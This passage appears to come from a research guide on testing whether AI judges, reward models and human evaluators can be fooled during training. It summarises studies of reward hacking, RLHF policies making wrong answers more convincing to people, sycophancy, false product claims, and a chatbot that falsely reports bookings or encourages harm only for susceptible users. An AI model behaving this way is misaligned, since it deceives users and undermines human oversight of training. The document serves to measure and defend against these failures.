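### How the curves differ from those for reward models

In the reward model experiments of Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell. In Zhou's and Wang's main experiments, true quality was flat or falling from the start, while the judges' acceptance rate rose. The judges accepted many wrong answers even before training. The policies also had little to gain from a better signal, since even rewarding correct answers improved them by only 2 to 5 points.

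Training against an AI judge does sometimes raise accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) also used GSM8K, training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The same model acted as the judge, and the reward was based on the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they rewarded correct answers. It collapsed only when they trained much longer, while the reward kept rising. The policy had begun to repeat its final answer and to assert that the answer must be correct.

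The different outcomes probably reflect how much each policy could still learn. The untrained model seems to have had most of the ability it needed, and a rough signal was enough to bring it out. Wang's policies had already practised on worked solutions, and Zhou's could not write out their reasoning. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which used harder problems and a policy with room to improve, accuracy under the judge's reward also rose before it fell.

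If a control run that uses the ground truth as the reward doesn't improve the policy either, the test can show whether training against the judge makes the policy worse, but not whether the judge is good enough to improve it.

Part of a rise in a curve can also come from how testers measure accuracy. In Wang's experiment, the accuracy of the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairs and then fell, much like a reward model curve. Those samples included some randomness in the choice of each word, whereas Wang's main test always took the most likely word. After 50 steps against the 3-billion-parameter judge, the two policies' accuracy on the held-out problems had risen by 13 and 23 points when Wang sampled with randomness, but by 0.4 and 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change, when Wang always took the most likely word.

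Training mostly made random samples more like the answer the policy was already most likely to give. Rewarding correct answers had the same effect early on. Users who receive randomly sampled answers would benefit, but this doesn't mean the policy can solve many new problems. Testers should measure accuracy on both random samples and the most likely answer, and base their conclusions on the setting developers will use.

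A judge's acceptance rate has a maximum, unlike the scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Once the judge accepts nearly everything, only the ground truth can show further decline.

### What small models on school mathematics leave open

Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the judges at most 8 billion, far smaller than the models that leading developers train. Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau, which suggests that scale helps. But among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the plateau was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. These results don't show how a much larger judge would do.

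Wang's judges gave one-word verdicts. A judge that reasons first might take longer to fool, but a policy might also find more elaborate ways to mislead it, as Liu and colleagues found. Wang stopped training after 150 to 250 steps, long before the point at which Liu and colleagues' policies changed most. More capable policies may also find tricks that small ones don't. The policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to write comments in the judge's name, which Wang never saw.

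School mathematics is unusual because a judge can often solve the problem itself. When Zhou made the 4-billion-parameter judge write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers, down from most of them. The judge could detect these errors but usually didn't without that step. Experiments on GSM8K can't show how quickly a policy would learn to exploit a judge that lacks this ability.

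## Testing whether trained outputs convince human evaluators without being more correct

A policy trained to win approval may learn to make its wrong outputs more convincing, as Zhou's policy did with an AI judge. This would mislead the many developers who treat human approval as the final check on whether a model has improved. Using tasks with known answers, testers can show people outputs from before and after training and compare the change in approval with the change in accuracy.

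### Three rewards and two tasks

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, with 45 evaluators and about 150 hours of human work. They distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic score that imitates human verdicts.

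The policy receives only the training reward. If it exploits an error in that reward that people would notice, they can reject the bad outputs. If the reward has the same weaknesses as the human judgments it imitates, the policy may learn to mislead people who had no part in its training.

The first task came from QuALITY, the reading test in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. For each question, the policy had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 test cases each. A program counted as correct if it passed all of that problem's test cases.

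Both policies had 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained Llama 2 against two reward models in separate runs. The task-specific one had learned from people's verdicts on 8,525 arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded the second policy, DeepSeek-Coder, for passing the two easiest test cases of each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

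The reading evaluators were 35 native English speakers from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test inputs. Evaluators did not know which policy had written an output, and none saw the same question twice.

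The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset. Evaluators stated how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps of 25%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $3 for each correct reading verdict and $1.50 for each incorrect one. For each programming verdict, they earned between $1 and $9, depending on their confidence and whether the verdict was right.

### What changed after training

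Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

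The false positive rate rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points on the reading questions and by 18.3 points on the programs. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the rise cannot come from a change in which questions the policy got wrong.

In the first set-up, the rise in approval understates the damage. Approval rose by only 6.0 points, but wrong verdicts rose by 15.6. If correctness stayed exactly level, evaluators wrongly accepted about 11 more outputs in every 100 and wrongly rejected about 5 more. In the other two set-ups, nearly all the additional errors were wrong acceptances.

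The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. The error rate rose for most evaluators in each of the three set-ups (71%, 76% and 90%), which rules out a few gullible people as the cause of the result.

The trained reading policy invented or selected evidence that fitted its answer, and its arguments were more consistent than those of the untrained policy, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming policy wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and it made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One of its programs passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test cases. The untrained policy's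 program for the same problem passed 58.3% of them but often failed an evaluator's first test.

As a control, the researchers trained policies on the true reward and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness increased, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone therefore does not explain the main result.

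The reading control rewarded only the choice of answer, so training did not push the policy to improve its arguments. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and answered "unsure", which counted as disapproval. The control therefore cannot show what would happen if an accurate reward also covered the argument.

### Objections to the design

Three minutes is too short to read a QuALITY passage, and the evaluators made many mistakes before training. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it cannot explain the rise by itself. Still, people with more time might have caught the new errors. Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit or compare more and less capable evaluators. They note that much of the feedback developers use comes from anonymous users who may spend only about a minute on a comparison. The result is therefore relevant to hurried ratings, but it is weak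 evidence about careful expert review.

The policies are also small and old. A current model would answer many of these questions correctly, leaving fewer wrong answers that could convince evaluators, but it could also argue better for the remaining ones. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

The researchers' reward, based on the two easiest test cases, correlated with their evaluators' verdicts at 0.59. This is almost as high as the evaluators' agreement with each other (0.63) and higher than the correlation between their verdicts and true correctness (0.49). The researchers use this comparison to defend a reward that otherwise seems designed to fail, and it does make the reward a reasonable imitation of a hurried programmer's judgment. The result does not apply directly to developers who reward programs for passing a thorough set of tests, because that is a different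 signal.

Wen and colleagues first chose 200 questions, half of which both versions of a policy got right and half of which both got wrong. They later added 50 that only one version got right, then reweighted the verdicts to represent the whole dataset. Reweighting affects approval, correctness and the overall error rate, but it has much less effect on the false positive rate, which they compared on the questions that both versions got wrong.

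The sample also limits precision. If the verdicts are treated as independent, chance can move a difference in approval by about 9 points with 250 questions per condition, and by more after reweighting. The 6-point rise is therefore weak evidence and the 9.4-point rise is borderline. The increases in false positive rates are probably real, but their size is uncertain because the rates are based on roughly 100 wrong answers per condition. The 95% intervals for these increases run from about 5 to 32 points for programs and from about 10 to 38 points for the reading set-ups.

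### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a more serious problem in the code for the reading experiments. During training, the policy received only the first 482 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, about a tenth of a typical one, and the reward models received none of the story. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the fragments given to the policy as containing too little information to answer the question.

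The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models could only score how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, the policy settled on always answering A or always answering B in about 98% of cases. The published starting policy already chose B 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning.

They first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer text. They also had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

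A further run used the new model and prompts but again left out the text that had been missing originally. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lack of improvement, while the original fall in accuracy also depended on the model or the prompts.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article, so a reward model that is not given the article imitates realistic supervision. They added that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that they had neither prompted the policy to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper presents the set-up as standard practice without ever mentioning the missing text.

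The critics are right that the reading experiments provide little evidence about ordinary training, in which developers would try to give both models the information they need. But the human measurements are still informative, because the evaluators did have the passage and accepted more wrong answers from a policy that had learned to score well with a reward model that did not have it.

The replication also only partly answers the question, because it covered one of the three set-ups and included no human evaluators. A policy can become more accurate while its remaining errors become more convincing, and nobody measured how often people would accept the 28% of answers that are still wrong at 72% accuracy. Settling this would require repeating the human evaluation with the full stories.

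The programming experiment is less affected because the policy received the whole problem description about two thirds of the time. However, training limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. The programming experiment is still the better evidence of the two, since its reward could at least detect many wrong programs.

### Preferences for agreeable answers

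A policy can also win approval by agreeing with the person who rates it, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic collected to train its assistants. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful responses, other things being equal.

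Best-of-n sampling with the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, using up to 32 responses, gave mixed results. As *n* grew, responses less often changed an answer to match the user's opinion or repeated the user's mistakes. But the selected responses were more sycophantic than those the same reward model selected when its input included an explicit request for truthful answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased feedback on arguments that users liked or disliked. The direction of the effect can thus depend on the optimization method, so a best-of-n test is a poor substitute for a training run here.

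Sharma and colleagues also tested responses to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the persuasive response scored higher much less often, but still 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers chose each persuasive response as the best of 4,096, so the results show what strong selection can achieve. They don't measure how much training changes people's error rate, because the researchers didn't compare these responses with unselected ones.

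*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) suggests that the bias toward validation in preference data is modest. In three large datasets, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Testers should therefore separate cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong, or they may count justified agreement as a failure.

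### Claims that the rater cannot check

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a simulated shop in which an AI assistant advises customers who can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of product features, which can show that a product has the feature the customer wants, show that it doesn't, or leave the entry blank. They compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model before and after it was trained for customer satisfaction, using 1,200 scenarios for each case.

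| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was about 7.4 times as likely to claim a feature when it was present as when it was absent. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely, so the claim had lost most of its value to the customer. Yet more than 80% of responses now received the highest satisfaction rating.

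Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. The estimates suggested that the model had not become much more confused about the facts, but that its claims depended less on its beliefs. Their index of this effect, one minus the absolute correlation between beliefs and claims, rose by 0.285. A policy can therefore do well on a test of knowledge and still mislead its users.

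Literally true but misleading statements did the most harm after training. The customer's estimated loss from them rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale. Such statements are difficult to measure, because even the human raters who checked the AI classifier's labels rarely agreed. The table's figures for explicit claims are more reliable, because the researchers knew what the assistant had been told.

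As in the reading experiments, the rater lacked the information needed to detect a false claim. Real satisfaction ratings have the same weakness, because customers usually rate a conversation before they have used the product. Testers can measure how much this affects ratings by collecting one right after the conversation and another after the customer has learned the facts.

### Policies that mislead only some users

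An average over all evaluators can hide a policy that behaves badly with only a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set-up, the assistant tried to book a trip and received an error that the user could not see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

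In another set-up, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful behaviour they were tempted by, and only 2% of them rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to encourage these users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them using cues in the conversation, even when the prompt did not describe them as gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this policy and the original model.

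No real people took part, so the experiment shows what a policy can learn from exploitable feedback but not how common such feedback is. A related problem has occurred in at least one real case, the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the policy usually has no information about them. A test with paid raters can therefore miss it. If 2% of conversations contain the cue that triggers the behaviour, about half of random samples of 35 conversations will not contain it. Testers need to draw prompts from the training conversations, group them by what they reveal about the user, and report results for each group.

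### Outputs that become harder to check

People can also become worse at judging a policy that isn't trained to please them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unintelligible.

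In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution and gave nearly 16,000 verdicts. Half of the solutions were correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably, where checking matters most.

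This seems to conflict with the control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on correctness did little to mislead people. The difference may come from the length of training or from the form of the outputs, since a long mathematical derivation can more easily become unreadable than a short argument about a story. Either way, a rise in human error does not prove that a policy has learned to persuade, because its outputs may only have become harder for people to read.

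### Running the test today

Before recruiting evaluators, testers should check that the policy and the training signal receive the information they need. They can give a person or a strong model exactly the text the policy receives and see whether the question is answerable. They should also look at the distribution of answers. In the reading experiments, noticing that the policy nearly always chose B would have revealed the problem in a few minutes.

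Testers then have the policies from before and after training answer the same questions, and grade the answers against the ground truth. They assign the answers to evaluators at random, without revealing which policy wrote them, and have different people evaluate the two answers to each question. The order in which evaluators see the answers also matters. In a pilot study, Kirchner and colleagues showed ten people solutions from successive training rounds in order over a month, so they could not separate the effect of training the model from the evaluators' practice or fatigue. In the main study, they mixed the solutions and limited each person to four hours.

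The main measure should be the false positive rate on questions that both the original and the trained policy get wrong. Suppose evaluators accept 20% of wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of wrong answers to hard ones, and the original policy's errors are split evenly between the two. Its false positive rate is 40%. If training fixes every easy error and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 60%, although the remaining wrong answers are no more convincing than before. Comparing the policies only on questions they both get wrong removes this effect.

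It may be hard to find enough questions that the policy gets wrong both before and after training. If it is wrong on 10% of questions before training and 5% afterwards, at most 5% qualify, so collecting 350 would take at least 7,000 questions. An automatic check can find them, so people need to judge only the selected outputs. With about 110 wrong outputs from each version of the policy, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 48% in how often evaluators accept wrong outputs, but detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350. With as many right outputs mixed in, the larger test needs 1,400 verdicts, or about 233 hours at ten minutes each. Several verdicts from one person are not fully independent, so testers should recruit more people before asking each person for more verdicts.

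Evaluators should have the time and tools they would have in practice. Wen and colleagues disabled copying so that evaluators could not paste programs into ChatGPT. That made sense for measuring unaided judgment, but reviewers now often work with AI assistants, so a test without one could overstate how easily they are fooled. Testers can give one group the usual assistant and another group none. The assistant should not be a copy of the policy, though even a different model may accept the same errors, as Zhou's transfer results show. A third, smaller group with no time limit would show whether evaluators can find the errors at all.

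If testers want to use evaluators' stated confidence, the payment scheme should reward honest reports. In the programming experiment, an evaluator who was completely unsure could expect $5 by claiming full confidence, $3 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting uncertainty. Claiming full confidence was always the best strategy, and Wen and colleagues warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. A payment such as $9 × (1 − (1 − *q*)²), where *q* is the probability the evaluator gave to the verdict that turned out to be right, makes honesty the best strategy.

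Testers also need to decide in advance which evaluators to exclude. Wen and colleagues dropped 10 of 45 reading evaluators and 10 of 20 programmers after a training phase, for reasons such as blindly agreeing with the model or cheating. Excluding them gives a cleaner measurement, but if the developer's real raters include such people, the test will make human oversight look more reliable than it is.

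Finally, testers should report how often evaluators accept correct outputs. If false positives rise while evaluators accept correct outputs as often as before, the wrong outputs have probably become more persuasive. If evaluators also reject correct outputs more often, the policy's outputs have become harder to check, and the developers may need to make them more readable as well as fix the reward.

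## Predicting before training which signals will fail

Training a policy against every candidate signal takes a lot of compute. Plesner and colleagues used about 11,300 GPU-hours to compare 12 AI judges this way. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* calls a full training run for each reward model prohibitively expensive and tries to predict the results from 12 cheaper metrics. Such tests can eliminate some bad signals before training, but different tests detect different failures.

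### Benchmark accuracy

The most common test that doesn't require training a policy is a benchmark of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the better answer higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of the trained policy, and reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of different quality. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that progress on benchmarks has not made reward models correspondingly more useful. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges with nearly equal benchmark scores led to very different policies.

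Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 benchmark designs on 14 open reward models for mathematics to find out what makes a benchmark predictive. To measure overoptimization directly, they first had a policy write 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems and applied best-of-n with each reward model. They then fitted one curve to the reward model's score and another to true accuracy. Their degree of overoptimization is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve, so it is zero if the curves coincide. Each reward model had to score more than 500,000 answers, so a good benchmark would save a lot of work.

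The table shows how well some of the designs predicted this measure for two policies. The figures are *r*², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit explains.

| Benchmark design | Mistral policy | Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written solution against one wrong answer from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| A right and a wrong answer, each in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
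| Solution rewritten by GPT-4o against one wrong answer from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Three right and three wrong answers from random models, share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| The same six answers, counted only if every right one beats every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design comes from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark. Its human-written solutions average 219 tokens and its machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can often pick the right answer by length or style without checking the mathematics. This shortcut is much less useful during training, when the reward model compares answers that all come from the same policy. Using several answers from different models also helps by testing the reward model on more kinds of mistakes.

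The degree of overoptimization predicted the results of best-of-64 and reinforcement learning well. Some agreement with the best-of-64 results was inevitable, because best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems is a point on the curve that defines the measure. The reinforcement learning result, with an *r*² above 0.7, is better evidence.

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing the benchmark that best predicts overoptimization. One design with an *r*² of nearly 0.9 for overoptimization reached only 0.74 for reinforcement learning, while another reached 0.83. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law. However, with 14 reward models, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.37 to 0.91, so the difference may be due to chance. The top figures in the table are probably somewhat too high, since they are the best of 16 attempts on the same few models.

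The approach also worked for programming, where it predicted best-of-16 results for nine reward models better than existing benchmarks did. On safety prompts, its *r*² was not statistically significant.

Benchmark gains can also come from overfitting to the benchmark. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues) tests for this by transforming a reward model's inputs in ways that should not change their meaning or ranking. If the model's ranking changes anyway, its scores depend on something other than quality, which a policy may learn to exploit.

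### Ranking answers to the same prompt

A judge's scores can correlate well with quality across a dataset even if the judge is poor at choosing between answers to one prompt. Some prompts are easy, so all their answers are good, and a judge that scores those answers highly will look accurate. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and so does reinforcement learning that rewards answers for scoring above their group's average.

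In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Subtracting each prompt's average reduced the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

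Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs it was meant to separate were tied. If four answers have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, selection is random and the expected quality is 0.74. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs were very easy, and the benefit was less consistent when choosing among four answers.

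Landesberg did not train any policies, and most of the answers came from different models or instructions. Answers sampled from a single policy are probably more alike and harder to rank. Testers should therefore draw several answers per prompt from the policy they intend to train, then report the tie rate and the correlation within prompts.

### Cheap graders that trained good policies

In fields without answer keys, testers can measure how often a cheap judge agrees with a stronger one. Plesner and colleagues screened 52 models as judges of answers to difficult medical questions. The models judged whether each answer met the weighted criteria in the question's rubric, such as whether it advises going to hospital. Among models that graded reliably enough to compare, agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 51% to 96%.

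The researchers chose 12 of these models as graders and used their verdicts to train Qwen3 policies on medical, legal and financial questions. Three reference judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the policies. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter policy on difficult medical questions. Agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of the grader's "met" verdicts that the reference judge also gave) and recall (the fraction of the reference judge's "met" verdicts that the grader also gave).

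| Grader used in training | Agreement (F1) | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| None (before training) | | 0.16 |

Low agreement correctly predicted that LFM2 would be a poor grader. When the smallest policy was trained with it, answers shrank from 808 tokens to about one. But agreement did not identify the best grader or predict the worst failure. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same agreement, yet training with Gemma produced a policy that tied for the best score, while training with Qwen3 left the policy worse than before. Qwen3 8B also failed with the two smaller policies, and the researchers could not explain why.

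Including this one failure greatly changes how useful agreement appears. Without the Qwen3 8B grader, simple accuracy explained about 65% of the variation in policy scores associated with the choice of grader. In an analysis of the 8-billion-parameter policies that included the Qwen3 8B grader, no measure of agreement explained more than about 10% of that variation.

Cheap graders nevertheless did well. Averaged over all three fields, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 1.0 point out of 100 below those trained with the best grader in each setting. Picking the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy lost 2.7 points on average, but 6.2 points on the full set of medical questions, where the policy achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Dropping the accuracy requirement raised the average loss only to 2.8 points. Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the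 training results, so their experiment doesn't show that a developer could have identified it before training.

The results are good evidence that many grading errors do little harm. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are random. A right answer then earns 0.6 more reward on average than a wrong one, instead of 1 more with a perfect judge. Learning is slower and noisier but still goes in the right direction. In earlier work that Plesner and colleagues cite, three of these researchers added random errors to rewards for programming tasks. Error rates of up to 20% lowered performance by only about one point.

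Consistent errors are different because a policy can learn to exploit them. Plesner and colleagues did not test for this, and the reference judges that scored the final policies may share the graders' biases. In the legal and financial runs, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every grader, which could reflect more useful detail or a shared preference for length. The compared policies had trained for only 50 to 100 steps, without controlled repeats. The study therefore supports using cheap graders for short runs but gives little information about how long they would hold up.

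### Exposure to known tricks

Testers can measure before training the product that Lyu and colleagues used to explain which trick a policy exploits first. They call it exposure, the expected number of times per training step that the policy is rewarded for a given trick:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs that use the trick × judge's false positive rate on the trick.

In an invented example, a policy produces 256 outputs per step. Before training, it uses trick A in 2% of outputs, and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. It uses trick B in 1% of outputs, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Trick A is therefore rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61), and trick B about 2.3 times. B would look like the bigger problem in an audit of the judge alone, but the policy is likely to exploit A first.

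In the main runs, exposure always predicted which trick the policy would exploit first, while the false positive rate alone did so only half the time. The researchers then trained six more policies with two tricks each, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different tricks. Exposure was correct for all six policies. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 98% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a closely related judge with 93% accuracy in only one.

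Exposure also roughly predicts when a policy will start exploiting a trick. The first trick usually took over after the policy had received a few hundred rewards for it, so the number of steps was roughly 280 divided by exposure, or about 90 steps for trick A. In the six later runs, exploitation began at 62% to 73% of the predicted step, so it is likely to begin somewhat earlier than the formula predicts. In the main runs, policies never exploited a trick with an exposure below 1.9. This threshold may not apply to other training settings, such as larger batches, where each rewarded output has less influence on the update.

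The measurements take little compute. Lyu and colleagues measured each trick's false positive rate by submitting it to the judge as an answer to 471 problems. They then sampled 4,000 outputs from the starting policy, about 5% of what one training run produces. If a trick appears in none of those outputs, its true frequency is probably below 0.075%, which would put its exposure at 256 outputs per step at no more than about 0.19.

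Policies exploited tricks only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, largely because of how training scales rewards within a group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight outputs, an accepted output receives a training weight of

√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*)).

Accepted outputs get a weight of 1.9 when the judge accepts 20% of outputs but only 0.7 when it accepts 64%, roughly the rates on hard and easy problems. Rejected outputs get a negative weight, so training makes a trick more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other outputs. Tricks A and B both meet this condition on hard problems. On easy problems, the judge accepts trick A 61% of the time, which is below 64%, so training would make it rarer. Testers who audit a judge on easy problems could therefore miss the trick that would spread on hard ones.

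Exposure does not predict what happens after the first trick takes over. In three of four runs resembling the example, the trick with the higher false positive rate replaced the first one after 10, 20 and 130 steps. By then the policy was using the first trick in most outputs, so the average reward was high and only a trick that the judge accepted even more often could become more common. Blocking one trick is therefore not enough. When the researchers blocked the trick that had become dominant in a run and repeated the training, the policy began exploiting another trick only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

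The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues taught the policy these tricks on purpose. Tricks replaced about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the policy in the main runs, and 3% to 4% in the six later runs. Without this preparation, only 19 of 174,760 outputs contained any of the tricks, and the policy exploited none within 300 steps. The experiment shows how to rank known tricks, but not how often they occur in ordinary policies. It also can't rank a trick nobody has thought of. For ordinary mistakes like those in Wang's experiments, testers could instead collect wrong answers from the starting policy that the judge accepts and group them by type of error. But nobody has shown that exposure works for such broad groups.

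### Scores that compare whole judges

Zhou proposes a risk score that needs no list of tricks:

risk = starting false positive rate × (1 − starting accuracy).

One possible predictor of failure is the share of the starting policy's outputs that are wrong but accepted by the judge. In Zhou's main experiment this share was 0.51, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy grew to 0.74 during training. When a Llama model graded its own answers, it accepted only 13% of the wrong ones, so the share was at most 0.13, and the gap grew less.

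Zhou uses the score only to rank settings by how vulnerable they are. Its success at this is partly expected, because the score is also the main part of the gap before training, and settings that start with a large gap will often end with one. The score is worse at predicting how far a judge will deteriorate. The 8-billion-parameter model had a lower score than the 4-billion-parameter one (0.30 against 0.51), but after training it accepted more of the wrong answers (93% against 89%). The score also can't predict the outcome of a single run, since Zhou's Gemma runs started from the same model and ended differently.

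Wang tested several such predictors more rigorously, comparing 11 measurements taken before training with the fooled fraction late in training across eight pairs of policy and judge. The rank correlation with the fooled fraction was 0.76 for the judge's AUC, 0.88 for Zhou's risk score, and 0.95 for the calibration slope, which was the best predictor. The calibration slope measures how quickly the probability of a correct answer rises as the judge's preference for "Yes" over "No" increases.

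With 11 candidates and only eight pairs, one candidate could easily look good by luck. Wang therefore fixed the chosen predictor and its forecasts in advance and tested them on three new judges. The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three. The slope's forecasts were off by 0.19 on average, against 0.10 for AUC. But a random ordering of three judges is correct one time in six, so the test doesn't establish that AUC is better. On Wang's figures, Zhou's score would also have ordered two pairs correctly. Because all three judges faced the same policy, that score depends only on their starting false positive rates. Two judges had almost equal rates (28% and 27%) but ended with fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.85.

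These measurements can help testers decide which judges to examine first, but none is accurate enough to justify skipping a training test. For example, two judges with the same AUC of 0.84 ended with fooled fractions of 0.67 and 0.82 against Wang's smaller policy.

### An order of checks

Testers can start with the cheapest check and drop signals as they fail.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
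|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with several right and wrong answers of similar length and style | Signals too weak to rank ordinary answers | Errors on the policy's own outputs |
| Ranking and false positive rate on the starting policy's answers to hard prompts | Signals that cannot separate these answers or that accept many wrong ones | Errors that become common only during training |
| Exposure of known tricks | Early exploitation of those tricks, if exposure is very low | Unknown tricks and later takeovers |
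| Best-of-n | Signals that make answers worse under selection | Tricks too rare to appear in the sample |
| Short training run on hard prompts | Signals that fail quickly | Failures that take longer to develop |

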